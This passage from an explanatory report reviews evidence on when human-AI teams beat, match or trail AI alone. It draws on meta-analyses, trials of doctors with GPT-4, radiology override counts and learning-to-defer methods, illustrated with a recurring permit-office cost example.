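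Different time limits may explain part of the difference. Many of the engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. Centaurs were probably at least as good as engines in those years, but the evidence doesn't show that they were much better.

Nobody can say exactly when human-engine teams lost their advantage over engines alone. When the study added engine games up to 2013, the freestyle entrants of 2005–2008 still led on matching moves and were roughly level on errors. *AI in Chess* puts the end of the centaur era at around 2014, and the current gap between engines and the best people at 820 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(820/400)), or about 0.9% of the available points, and so will rarely know when to overrule the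 engine.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured quality or the size of errors. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a standard measure called Hedges' *g*:

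*g* = (team's average score − average score it is compared with) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. If it is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that the team scored about 5 points higher, ignoring the formula's small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The typical experiment therefore found augmentation but no synergy, and leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have been better on the measures the researchers used. The table breaks down the second comparison.

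| Team compared with its better member | Results | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
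| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | +0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The results differed most between tasks where the AI was better alone and tasks where the person was. Teams achieved synergy when the person was better (an average of 0.46 across 121 results), but did clearly worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54 across 249 results). The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. Weighting the two figures by the number of results gives (249 × −0.54 + 121 × 0.46) / 370 = −0.21, which is close to the actual average. By the same calculation, the average would have been positive if the AI had been better in fewer than 46% of the results, instead of 67%. As AI improves, it will probably be better on a larger share of tasks.

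One of the pooled papers, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), shows both outcomes with the same set-up. People saw an AI's answer before giving their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better by itself. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

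A rough calculation shows how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two was right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Choosing between them at random would have been right on 64% of the reviews and 77% of the birds. People therefore got about a fifth of the possible gain over random choice on the reviews, but almost three quarters on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The next section examines this and other explanations.

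Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had better results than those that involved choosing an answer. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may be because creative work mixes ideas, which people can supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. But only 34 results come from such tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. (The difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.)

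Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference to synergy, although researchers have put a lot of work into both. In over 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to tell whether this helps.

### What the average leaves out

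The results vary widely. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team did better than both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 results (44%). An organisation therefore can't conclude from the average that its own team would do worse than its AI.

The experiments are also old. Those published in 2022 and 2023 show no clear effect in either direction, as Recchia and colleagues point out. The type of AI may explain part of this. The *g* was −0.59 for teams using simpler statistical models and −0.02 for teams using deep learning, the technology behind today's AI.

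An average can also hide the errors that matter most. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early draft argued that organisations keep people involved in bail decisions or radiology because they worry about rare, severe errors, not because they expect a better average. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that weight each error by its cost, as the expected-cost rule does. They also note that augmentation is the right test where the law or ethics rules out using the AI alone.

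Most of the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Those that did had somewhat more synergy, though the evidence is tentative. Feedback doesn't always help, since the physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues learned every patient's outcome and still trusted a meaningless classification.

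### Newer evidence on generative AI

Newer studies do not support the idea that teams are catching up with their better member, though the results from 2022 and 2023 might have suggested it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. As of October 2026, their analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the second figure is −0.20, still clearly negative.

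This is also the best recent evidence from outside medicine. The search for papers drew on earlier reviews of education, software development, office work, creative work and clinical medicine. But only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 88% can show augmentation but not synergy.

The AI alone did much better than people alone on decision tasks, and about equally well on creative tasks. Teams came closer to synergy, or achieved more of it, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. This association comes from comparing different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust for the number of features they examined, so it is only a reason to test divided work.

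AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the figures, so the analysis may contain mistakes that a careful person would have avoided. A model from a different company checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the selections in the first round and 83% in the second, and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Few of the papers can have tested the strongest models of late 2026, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

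### Trials with doctors

Some of the most detailed comparisons come from medicine. Three trials tested doctors working with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and also tested GPT-4 alone. They are now mainly of historical interest as tests of AI's ability, but they show how much a team's results can depend on how it works.

#### Diagnosis with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work on up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as medical reference sites and Google. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group they came from, giving points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

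The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores are percentages of the points on a marking scheme, not of patients diagnosed correctly.

The 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, which the graders marked along with the doctors' answers. The researchers had improved the prompt over several rounds, and most of the doctors probably wouldn't have written one like it, since only 3 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group used such tools every week and nobody trained them. Part of the 16-point gap between the doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone may therefore come from the prompt rather than the doctors' judgement.

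GPT-4 also did only part of a doctor's job. Clinicians had already questioned and examined each patient, ordered the first tests and summarised the results. Goh and colleagues warn against using their trial to argue for AI diagnosis without a doctor.

*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the trial rules out a large benefit from giving doctors GPT-4 but not a modest one, because the 95% interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. It also notes that the suggested causes, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing correct suggestions, remain untested.

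#### Treatment decisions

In a trial of decisions about patient care, such as which tests to order and how to treat, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports on 92 doctors who worked through up to five cases between November 2023 and April 2024, learning more about each patient as they went. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

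The comparison between assisted doctors and GPT-4 alone is imprecise, because GPT-4 alone answered only 25 times. After adjustment, the assisted doctors scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The marking scheme may also have favoured anyone with a chatbot, since it gave points for correct ideas and didn't deduct any for wrong ones. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

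The doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. They scored higher, but graders judged that a similar share of their answers could cause severe harm (7.7%, compared with 7.5% for the other group).

#### Changing how doctors and AI work together

After the disappointing diagnosis trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more structured way of working would help, using the same cases and marking scheme with 70 doctors. A customised GPT-4 assessed each case, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and commented on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first and could then revise it.

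Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either team's score. According to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the AI's score comes from 30 of its own first answers, five for each case, which graders marked without knowing their source.

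GPT-4 alone did about as well as in the first trial, so Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working for the doctors' improvement. That is plausible, but the doctors may also have become better at using AI. In the first trial, 16% of the doctors used AI every week, compared with 39% in this one.

The order made little difference to the total score, which was 3 points higher when people saw the AI's answer first, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, seeing the AI's answer first gave an advantage of 8.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

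This and the earlier advice to have people decide before they see the AI's answer can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Deciding first protects people from wrong advice but may also make them slower to accept good advice. Here the AI scored 87% and the doctors 75%, so accepting more of its advice usually helped.

Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's assessment improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI was less independent than the researchers had intended. They had told it to assess each case before considering the doctor's answer, but in a sample of cases where the doctor went first, its assessment included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore not show the AI the first one.

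#### Certified software against ordinary search

Some of the gain among the doctors who answered first may also have come from looking at the case a second time. A 2026 trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues shows how large that effect can be. In the trial, as described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with help. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system for supporting diagnosis, and the other used ordinary search tools.

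The share of cases in which the doctors' first choice was correct rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary search. Without the search group for comparison, the AI would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 percentage points.

Doctors did work faster with the AI, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 seconds with ordinary search. Under the expected-cost rule, equal accuracy in less than half the time is a benefit if the AI's fee is lower than the value of the time saved. The comparison is between two groups of doctors, so it cannot show whether either group did better than the AI would have done alone.

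#### The wider medical evidence

Medical studies also show a gain over people alone, but a much smaller one than in either of the general meta-analyses. Tretow, Ergon and colleagues' meta-analysis of 42 studies up to June 2026 found that language models improve doctors' diagnoses by a *g* of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

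*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with AI did not always beat the AI alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes another analysis, of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams rarely achieved synergy and that junior doctors gained more than senior ones. The analysis also found larger gains when doctors saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, which fits the trial by Everett and colleagues.

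Newer models have a much larger lead over doctors working alone. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine specialists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

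Brodeur and colleagues also compared AI with doctors in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. It drew headlines about AI beating doctors in emergency medicine. Seampoint points out in *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* that the emergency medicine part was a retrospective analysis of 76 cases from one hospital, not a trial. Seampoint also criticizes the news coverage for leaving out the comparisons that showed no significant difference.

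None of these comparisons shows what a doctor and a current model would achieve together. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, though, synergy becomes less likely as the AI's lead grows. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* concluded that AI alone will quite possibly overtake doctors who use AI, at least in some areas of care.

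### When teams beat, matched or trailed the AI

The table compares the experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Where the AI was better than the person, the last column shows how much of the gap between them the team closed. 0% means the team did as well as the person, and 100% means it did as well as the AI.

| Experiment | Person | AI | Team | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
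| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Team beat both |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Diagnosis with a chatbot | 74% | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, AI's answer first | 75% | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| Diagnosis, AI's answer second | 75% | 87% | 82% | 58% |
| Treatment decisions | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 91% |

Only one team here beat the AI, and in that team the person alone was better than the AI alone, as the 2024 meta-analysis would lead us to expect. The same was arguably true of early centaur chess, when strong players could still see things that engines missed.

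Teams did almost as well as the AI when every doctor saw its full assessment of the case, but much worse than the AI when doctors had to work out what to ask a chatbot. This difference in how doctors got the AI's advice can't be the whole explanation, because doctors in the treatment trial had much the same chatbot and still roughly matched it. GPT-4's lead was smaller in that trial, at 8 points instead of 18, and treatment questions often have several good answers, so doctors may have had less reason to reject its suggestions.

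A team that is only as accurate as the AI still costs more than the AI alone, because the person has to be paid. In the permit office, the clerk is right in 94% of cases and the AI in 96%. Suppose the clerk decides every case with the AI's advice, and this closes 80% of the gap, making 95.6% of decisions right. If a wrong decision costs 200, each case costs 12.10 for the clerk and the AI plus 0.044 × 200 for errors, a total of 20.90. That is less than the 24 for the clerk alone, but far more than the 8.10 for the AI alone.

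At that error cost, even a team that never made a mistake would be too expensive, at 12.10 per case. If a wrong decision costs 2,000, the team is worth paying for only if it errs in fewer than (80.10 − 12.10) / 2,000 = 3.4% of cases. The AI alone errs in 4%, so the team would have to be more accurate than the AI, and teams usually aren't when the AI is better than the person.

The earlier calculations in which a clerk reviews the AI's decisions also depend on synergy. They assume that the clerk catches half of the AI's errors and never rejects a right answer, which would make the reviewed decisions more accurate than those of the clerk or the AI alone. Review can work that well when errors are easy to see, as with a missing certificate, but the experiments give little reason to expect it in general. Before paying for review, the office should use past applications with known outcomes to compare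 the decisions of the clerk alone, the AI alone, and the clerk reviewing the AI.

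## Why can adding a person lower accuracy?

A person who sees the AI's answer can always copy it, so a team never has to do worse than the AI. When a team does worse, the person has replaced the AI's right answers with wrong ones more often than they have corrected its mistakes. Researchers can't tell how this happens from final scores alone. They have to record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision in every case.

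### When do overrides help?

As an earlier section noted, overrides in yes-or-no decisions improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved that the same condition settles whether a team achieves synergy, provided that the AI is more accurate than the person and the team changes nothing when the two agree. Wherever the team follows the AI, it scores the same as the AI, so

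team's correct decisions − AI's correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides

When the person is the more accurate partner, the pair is more accurate than the person alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when giving up their own answer for the AI's.

In one study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Their first answers were right in 76% of 1,548 readings, and the AI's in 80%. The radiologists' first answers differed from the AI's in 507 readings.

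| After disagreeing with the AI, the radiologist | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| kept their own answer | 202 | 238 |
| switched to the AI's answer | 46 | 21 |

The overrides therefore reduced the number of correct decisions by 36. In another 12 readings, radiologists changed an answer that they and the AI had agreed on, and 11 of those changes were mistakes. Altogether, the team got 46 fewer readings right than the AI alone, which left the team's accuracy at 77%.

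In disagreements, the radiologists kept their own answer almost as often when they were wrong (84% of cases) as when they were right (91%).

Doctors in another of the studies, who judged video clips of growths in the bowel, chose much better between their own answers and the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. They kept it in 64% of the disagreements where it was right and only 23% of those where it was wrong. The team scored 80%, compared with 77% for the doctors alone and 73% for the AI. The team beat the higher of those two scores because switching to the AI's answer was right 827 times and wrong 540 times.

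The counts also show how selective a person has to be. If the team changes nothing when the two agree, it beats the AI only if

(share kept when the person is right) / (share kept when the person is wrong) > (disagreements the AI gets right) / (disagreements the person gets right)

To break even on the knee scans, the radiologists had to be 284 / 223 = 1.27 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong, but they were only 0.91 / 0.84 = 1.08 times as likely. In the permit office, if the clerk's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is right in 576 of their 952 disagreements a year and the clerk in 376. The clerk would therefore have to be 576 / 376 = 1.53 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. If the AI were right in 99% of cases instead of 96%, that ratio would rise to 6.3, because the clerk would have fewer AI mistakes to correct.

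A clerk who insisted as often as the knee radiologists did would raise the office's wrong decisions from 400 a year to about 542. One who chose as well as the bowel specialists would lower them to about 294. A clerk's time costs 120,000 a year for all 10,000 cases. If a wrong decision costs 2,000, the second clerk would prevent losses of about 212,000 a year, which is more than the cost of the clerk's time. The first would add losses of about 284,000 a year on top of that cost.

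Doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined: those on bowel growths, spinal X-rays and videos of ulcerative colitis. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI. The largest gain was in the X-ray study, where the team scored 88% and neither the doctors nor the AI reached 80% alone, but this result is based on only 288 readings. In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate alone, and the doctors' overrides were wrong more often than right.

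Only the X-ray and bowel-growth studies used real AI systems. The other five, including the knee study, used simulated ones, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. So none of the seven tested doctors with a real AI that outperformed them.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the four failures occurred because doctors rejected too many of the AI's right answers. In those four studies, doctors kept their own answer in 68–87% of all disagreements with the AI. They seldom gave up a right answer, keeping it in 85–91% of the disagreements where they were right. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

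Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell which overrides were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a hospital system that introduced an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Over two years, the share of flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, but this doesn't show whether their decisions became more accurate.

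When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the AI. Many of these overrides may have been false alarms. But treatment could have dissolved some of the clots before the second scan, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't.

### Why is no fixed rule safe?

An organisation could use a fixed rule instead of relying on a person to judge when to override the AI. For example, it could average the two parties' probabilities or follow whichever party is more confident. However, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proved that any fixed rule that doesn't practically always follow the same party will, in some situations, do worse than the weaker of the two, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

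This small example uses the method of their proof. The permit office has 18 applications and approves those with more than a 50% chance of qualifying.

| Applications | Do they qualify? | AI's estimate | Clerk's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| 1 | No | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| 6 | No | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| 2 | Yes | 25% | 67% | 46% |
| 1 | No | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | No | 25% | 0% | 13% |

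The AI is calibrated. It rates three applications at 67%, and two of them qualify. It rates eight at 25%, and again two qualify. None of the seven it rates at 0% qualify. The same is true of the clerk's ratings. Either of them alone, approving applications rated above 50%, would decide 15 of the 18 correctly. The average of their two ratings never exceeds 50%, so using the average means refusing every application and getting only 14 right. Following whoever is more confident has the same result, because 25% is further from 50% than 67% is.

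Calibration describes all the cases the AI rates at 67% taken together, and the clerk's opinion may pick out an unusual group of them. In this office, all four applications that one party rates at 67% and the other at 25% qualify. If the office knew this, it could approve those four, refuse the rest and get all 18 right. In a different office, the same pair of estimates might be a reason to refuse.

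The theorem covers yes-or-no decisions in which every error counts the same, and it doesn't show how often adding a person lowers accuracy. Combining opinions often works well when their errors are independent, as in a large jury whose members each make up their own mind. A person and an AI who read the same file can't assume their errors are independent. But they can learn from past cases when to follow the person and when to follow the AI, if someone has recorded both estimates and the outcome.

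Peng and colleagues also point to an exception. A calibrated party that is completely certain can safely overrule the other, so one party could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough, because a party with that confidence may be right much less often when the other disagrees.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When people combine an AI's estimate with their own, they make predictable mistakes. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined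 opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI, an academic model published in 2019, used only the X-rays, but it still agreed with the experts more closely than 78% of the participants did. Showing participants its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, even though the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%. They became more accurate when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

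To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists formed their final opinions:

log odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log odds without AI

The odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). The AI's evidence is the log odds of its estimate minus the log odds for an average patient. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 but count only the new part of the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and also treated all of it as new, although it came from the same X-ray they had read.

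Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist less accurate in this model, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Counting evidence twice can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is also 30%, based on the same shadow and nothing else. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. But the AI's 30% is far above the average, so it looks like further evidence of disease. A radiologist who treated it as entirely new evidence and gave it full weight would go up to 62%. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate rises to about 40%.

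The AI brought radiologists about 10 percentage points closer to the experts' verdict in the quarter of assessments where the model predicts that it should help despite the double counting. In the rest, it moved them 3 to 4 points further away on average, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes, from theory alone, that an informative AI can make people's decisions worse if they misjudge how much its information overlaps with their own.

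The participants had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, so radiologists who had used it for years might do better. The experts' verdict could also be wrong in some cases, although the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases with a clear verdict.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People can also rely too little on an AI because they think too highly of their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found this among members of the public who checked factual statements online with an AI's help. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. In a formula like the one for the radiologists, participants gave a weight of 0.8 to the AI and 1.6 to their own information. The researchers estimate that correcting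 their overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1.

The radiologists may have been less overconfident because they judge X-rays every day. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that such experience teaches people how far to trust their own readings. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and AI systems. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment in which participants gave an AI's recommendations too little weight, even though AI is often more accurate than people.

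The remedy depends on why adding a person lowers accuracy. An organisation can show experienced staff how often the AI is right when they disagree with it, while people who overrate themselves need to see their own mistakes.

People can also try less hard when they have an AI's answer. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. The harm was modest, judging by the researchers' estimate of how often participants would have been right from their own information alone. Seeing the AI's answers lowered this by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated as probably false, but by only 0.1 points overall. Reduced effort can't explain the radiology result, because radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI.

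Automation bias could do more damage in jobs where the person is there to catch the AI's mistakes. People who save their effort for the cases where the AI is unsure will look least carefully at its confident errors, and the bias can mislead even those who do look.

People can therefore trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, won't fix both. If the knee radiologists had dropped half of their overrides at random, about 101 right and 119 wrong overrides would have remained. Their score would have moved closer to the AI's but stayed below it. To beat the AI, they needed to choose better which of its answers to override.

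### What can a person still add?

A person has good reason to override the AI when they have relevant information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in the 1950s. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can better predict whether he will go tonight.

In the radiology experiment, the clinical history played this role. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. Seeing the history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' verdict. The experts had seen it too, so agreement with them may somewhat overstate the history's value. Radiologists have this advantage only as long as the AI lacks the history. Privacy rules made it hard to train the 2019 model on patients' notes, but a hospital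 may be able to give them to a newer AI that reads text as well as images.

A person can also help without extra facts if they and the AI make mistakes in different cases. In the study of bowel growths, which used a real AI, the doctors' first answers were right in 52% of the readings that the AI got wrong. At least one of the two, doctor or AI, was right in 87% of all readings, and the team scored 80%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have added seven points, but nobody can do that without knowing the right answer.

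The radiology experiment gives a more realistic idea of what is possible. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how accurate a statistical formula could be if it combined a radiologist's estimates with the AI's. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher rating than one without it. The formula reached 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists' estimates did add useful information, but even ideal use of it would have improved only slightly on the AI.

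How an AI presents its work may affect whether people's mistakes stay different from its own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. People relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it gave its verdict and confidence, but not when they were given only search results and relevant quotations. Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people tend to miss, even if that makes the AI less accurate on its own.

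In the permit office, a clerk who rereads the form the AI has already read probably has little to add, but one who has just spoken to the fire inspector may know that the café's certificate has been withdrawn. The office could ask clerks to record the fact behind each override and whether it was in the file. Once enough outcomes are known, it can compare the accuracy of overrides based on facts outside the file with the accuracy of the others. If the others were wrong more often than right, clerks should stop making them.

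## Should each case go to the AI, to a person, or to both?

If people choose badly when to override an AI, an organisation can instead decide in advance who handles which cases. The simplest method is Chow's rule, which sends a person the cases where the AI is unsure. In the permit office, though, using this rule meant assuming that the clerk was equally good at all of them.

The office's AI is unsure about 1,000 applications a year and gets 22% of them wrong. Suppose half of them are for street stalls, where the clerk errs 2% of the time, and half are for work on historic buildings, where the clerk errs 30% of the time. If a wrong decision costs 200, leaving all 1,000 to the AI costs 44,000 in mistakes. Giving them all to the clerk also costs 44,000, with 12,000 for the clerk's time and 32,000 for mistakes. Giving the clerk only the street stalls and leaving the rest to the AI costs 30,000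 in total. But the AI is equally unsure about both kinds, so the office can't use its confidence to decide which applications to give the clerk.

High confidence isn't enough reason to give the AI a case either. If a wrong decision costs 2,000, the AI decides any case in which it is more than 93.4% confident under Chow's rule. Suppose it is 95% confident about a type of application that the clerk gets right 99.5% of the time. The AI's decision then has an expected cost of 100, compared with 22 for the clerk's.

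### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which means training a system to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account. Their example is an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, but is bad at recognising melanomas without dark pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor because the AI is unsure. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should decide.

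The system either answers each case or passes it to a person. Training minimises the total loss, counting the AI's loss on the cases it decides and the person's loss on the rest. If the person's expected loss were the same in every case, the method would amount to Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues tested it on simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out what the best possible system would do when all errors cost the same. It would pass a case on whenever

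*P*(person is right | case) ≥ *P*(AI's best answer is right | case)

To learn which cases to pass to a person, a system needs the information the AI would have had, the correct answer and the person's decision for each past case. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass it on" as one more answer the system can give. Training always rewards the correct answer, and also rewards passing the case on if the person was right.

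An organisation could instead train one program to make the decisions and another to predict when the person is right, and then compare their confidence in each case. The drawback is that some of the first program's training goes to cases the person would handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag tested both approaches on sorting small photographs into ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the rest. With only 2,000 training photographs, their method got 70.1% right and the separate programs got 62.3%.

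The person's decisions are often the scarcest of the three kinds of data. In another test on photographs, Mozannar and Sontag had expert answers for only 5,000 of 55,000 training images. They trained a program on those 5,000 to predict which images the expert would get wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The system decided 52% of new images itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the others to the expert. Together, the system and the expert got 96.3% right, compared with 95.2% for the expert alone. The expert was again simulated, this time from the answers of real people.

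The permit office may find it harder to get the correct answers than the clerks' decisions, because wrong approvals rarely lead to an appeal. A system trained only on appealed cases would learn whether the AI or the clerks are better at those cases, and the result may not hold for the others. The office would do better to have a senior colleague decide a random sample of old applications again.

Dividing cases can also make decisions less fair. Mozannar and Sontag trained a program to detect offensive tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the program alone and 3 points for a simulated expert. When the more confident of the two decided each case, the gap rose to 44.9 points. An organisation therefore has to check the combined decisions for bias, even if it has checked the AI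 and the staff separately.

Newer methods can choose among several people. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on missing expert answers and on limiting how many cases each person gets. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who change over time.

### How well do people do when they see the AI's estimate?

Learning to defer chooses between the AI and a person. A person can also see the AI's estimate before deciding, and the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how to tell when that is worthwhile. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and received a small payment for each correct answer. They could look things up online, but the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access.

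The researchers first calibrated the AI. They sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were actually true. They then measured *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate *x* that it is true. The AI alone would call a statement true if *x* is above 50% and false otherwise, so it would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The AI should decide wherever

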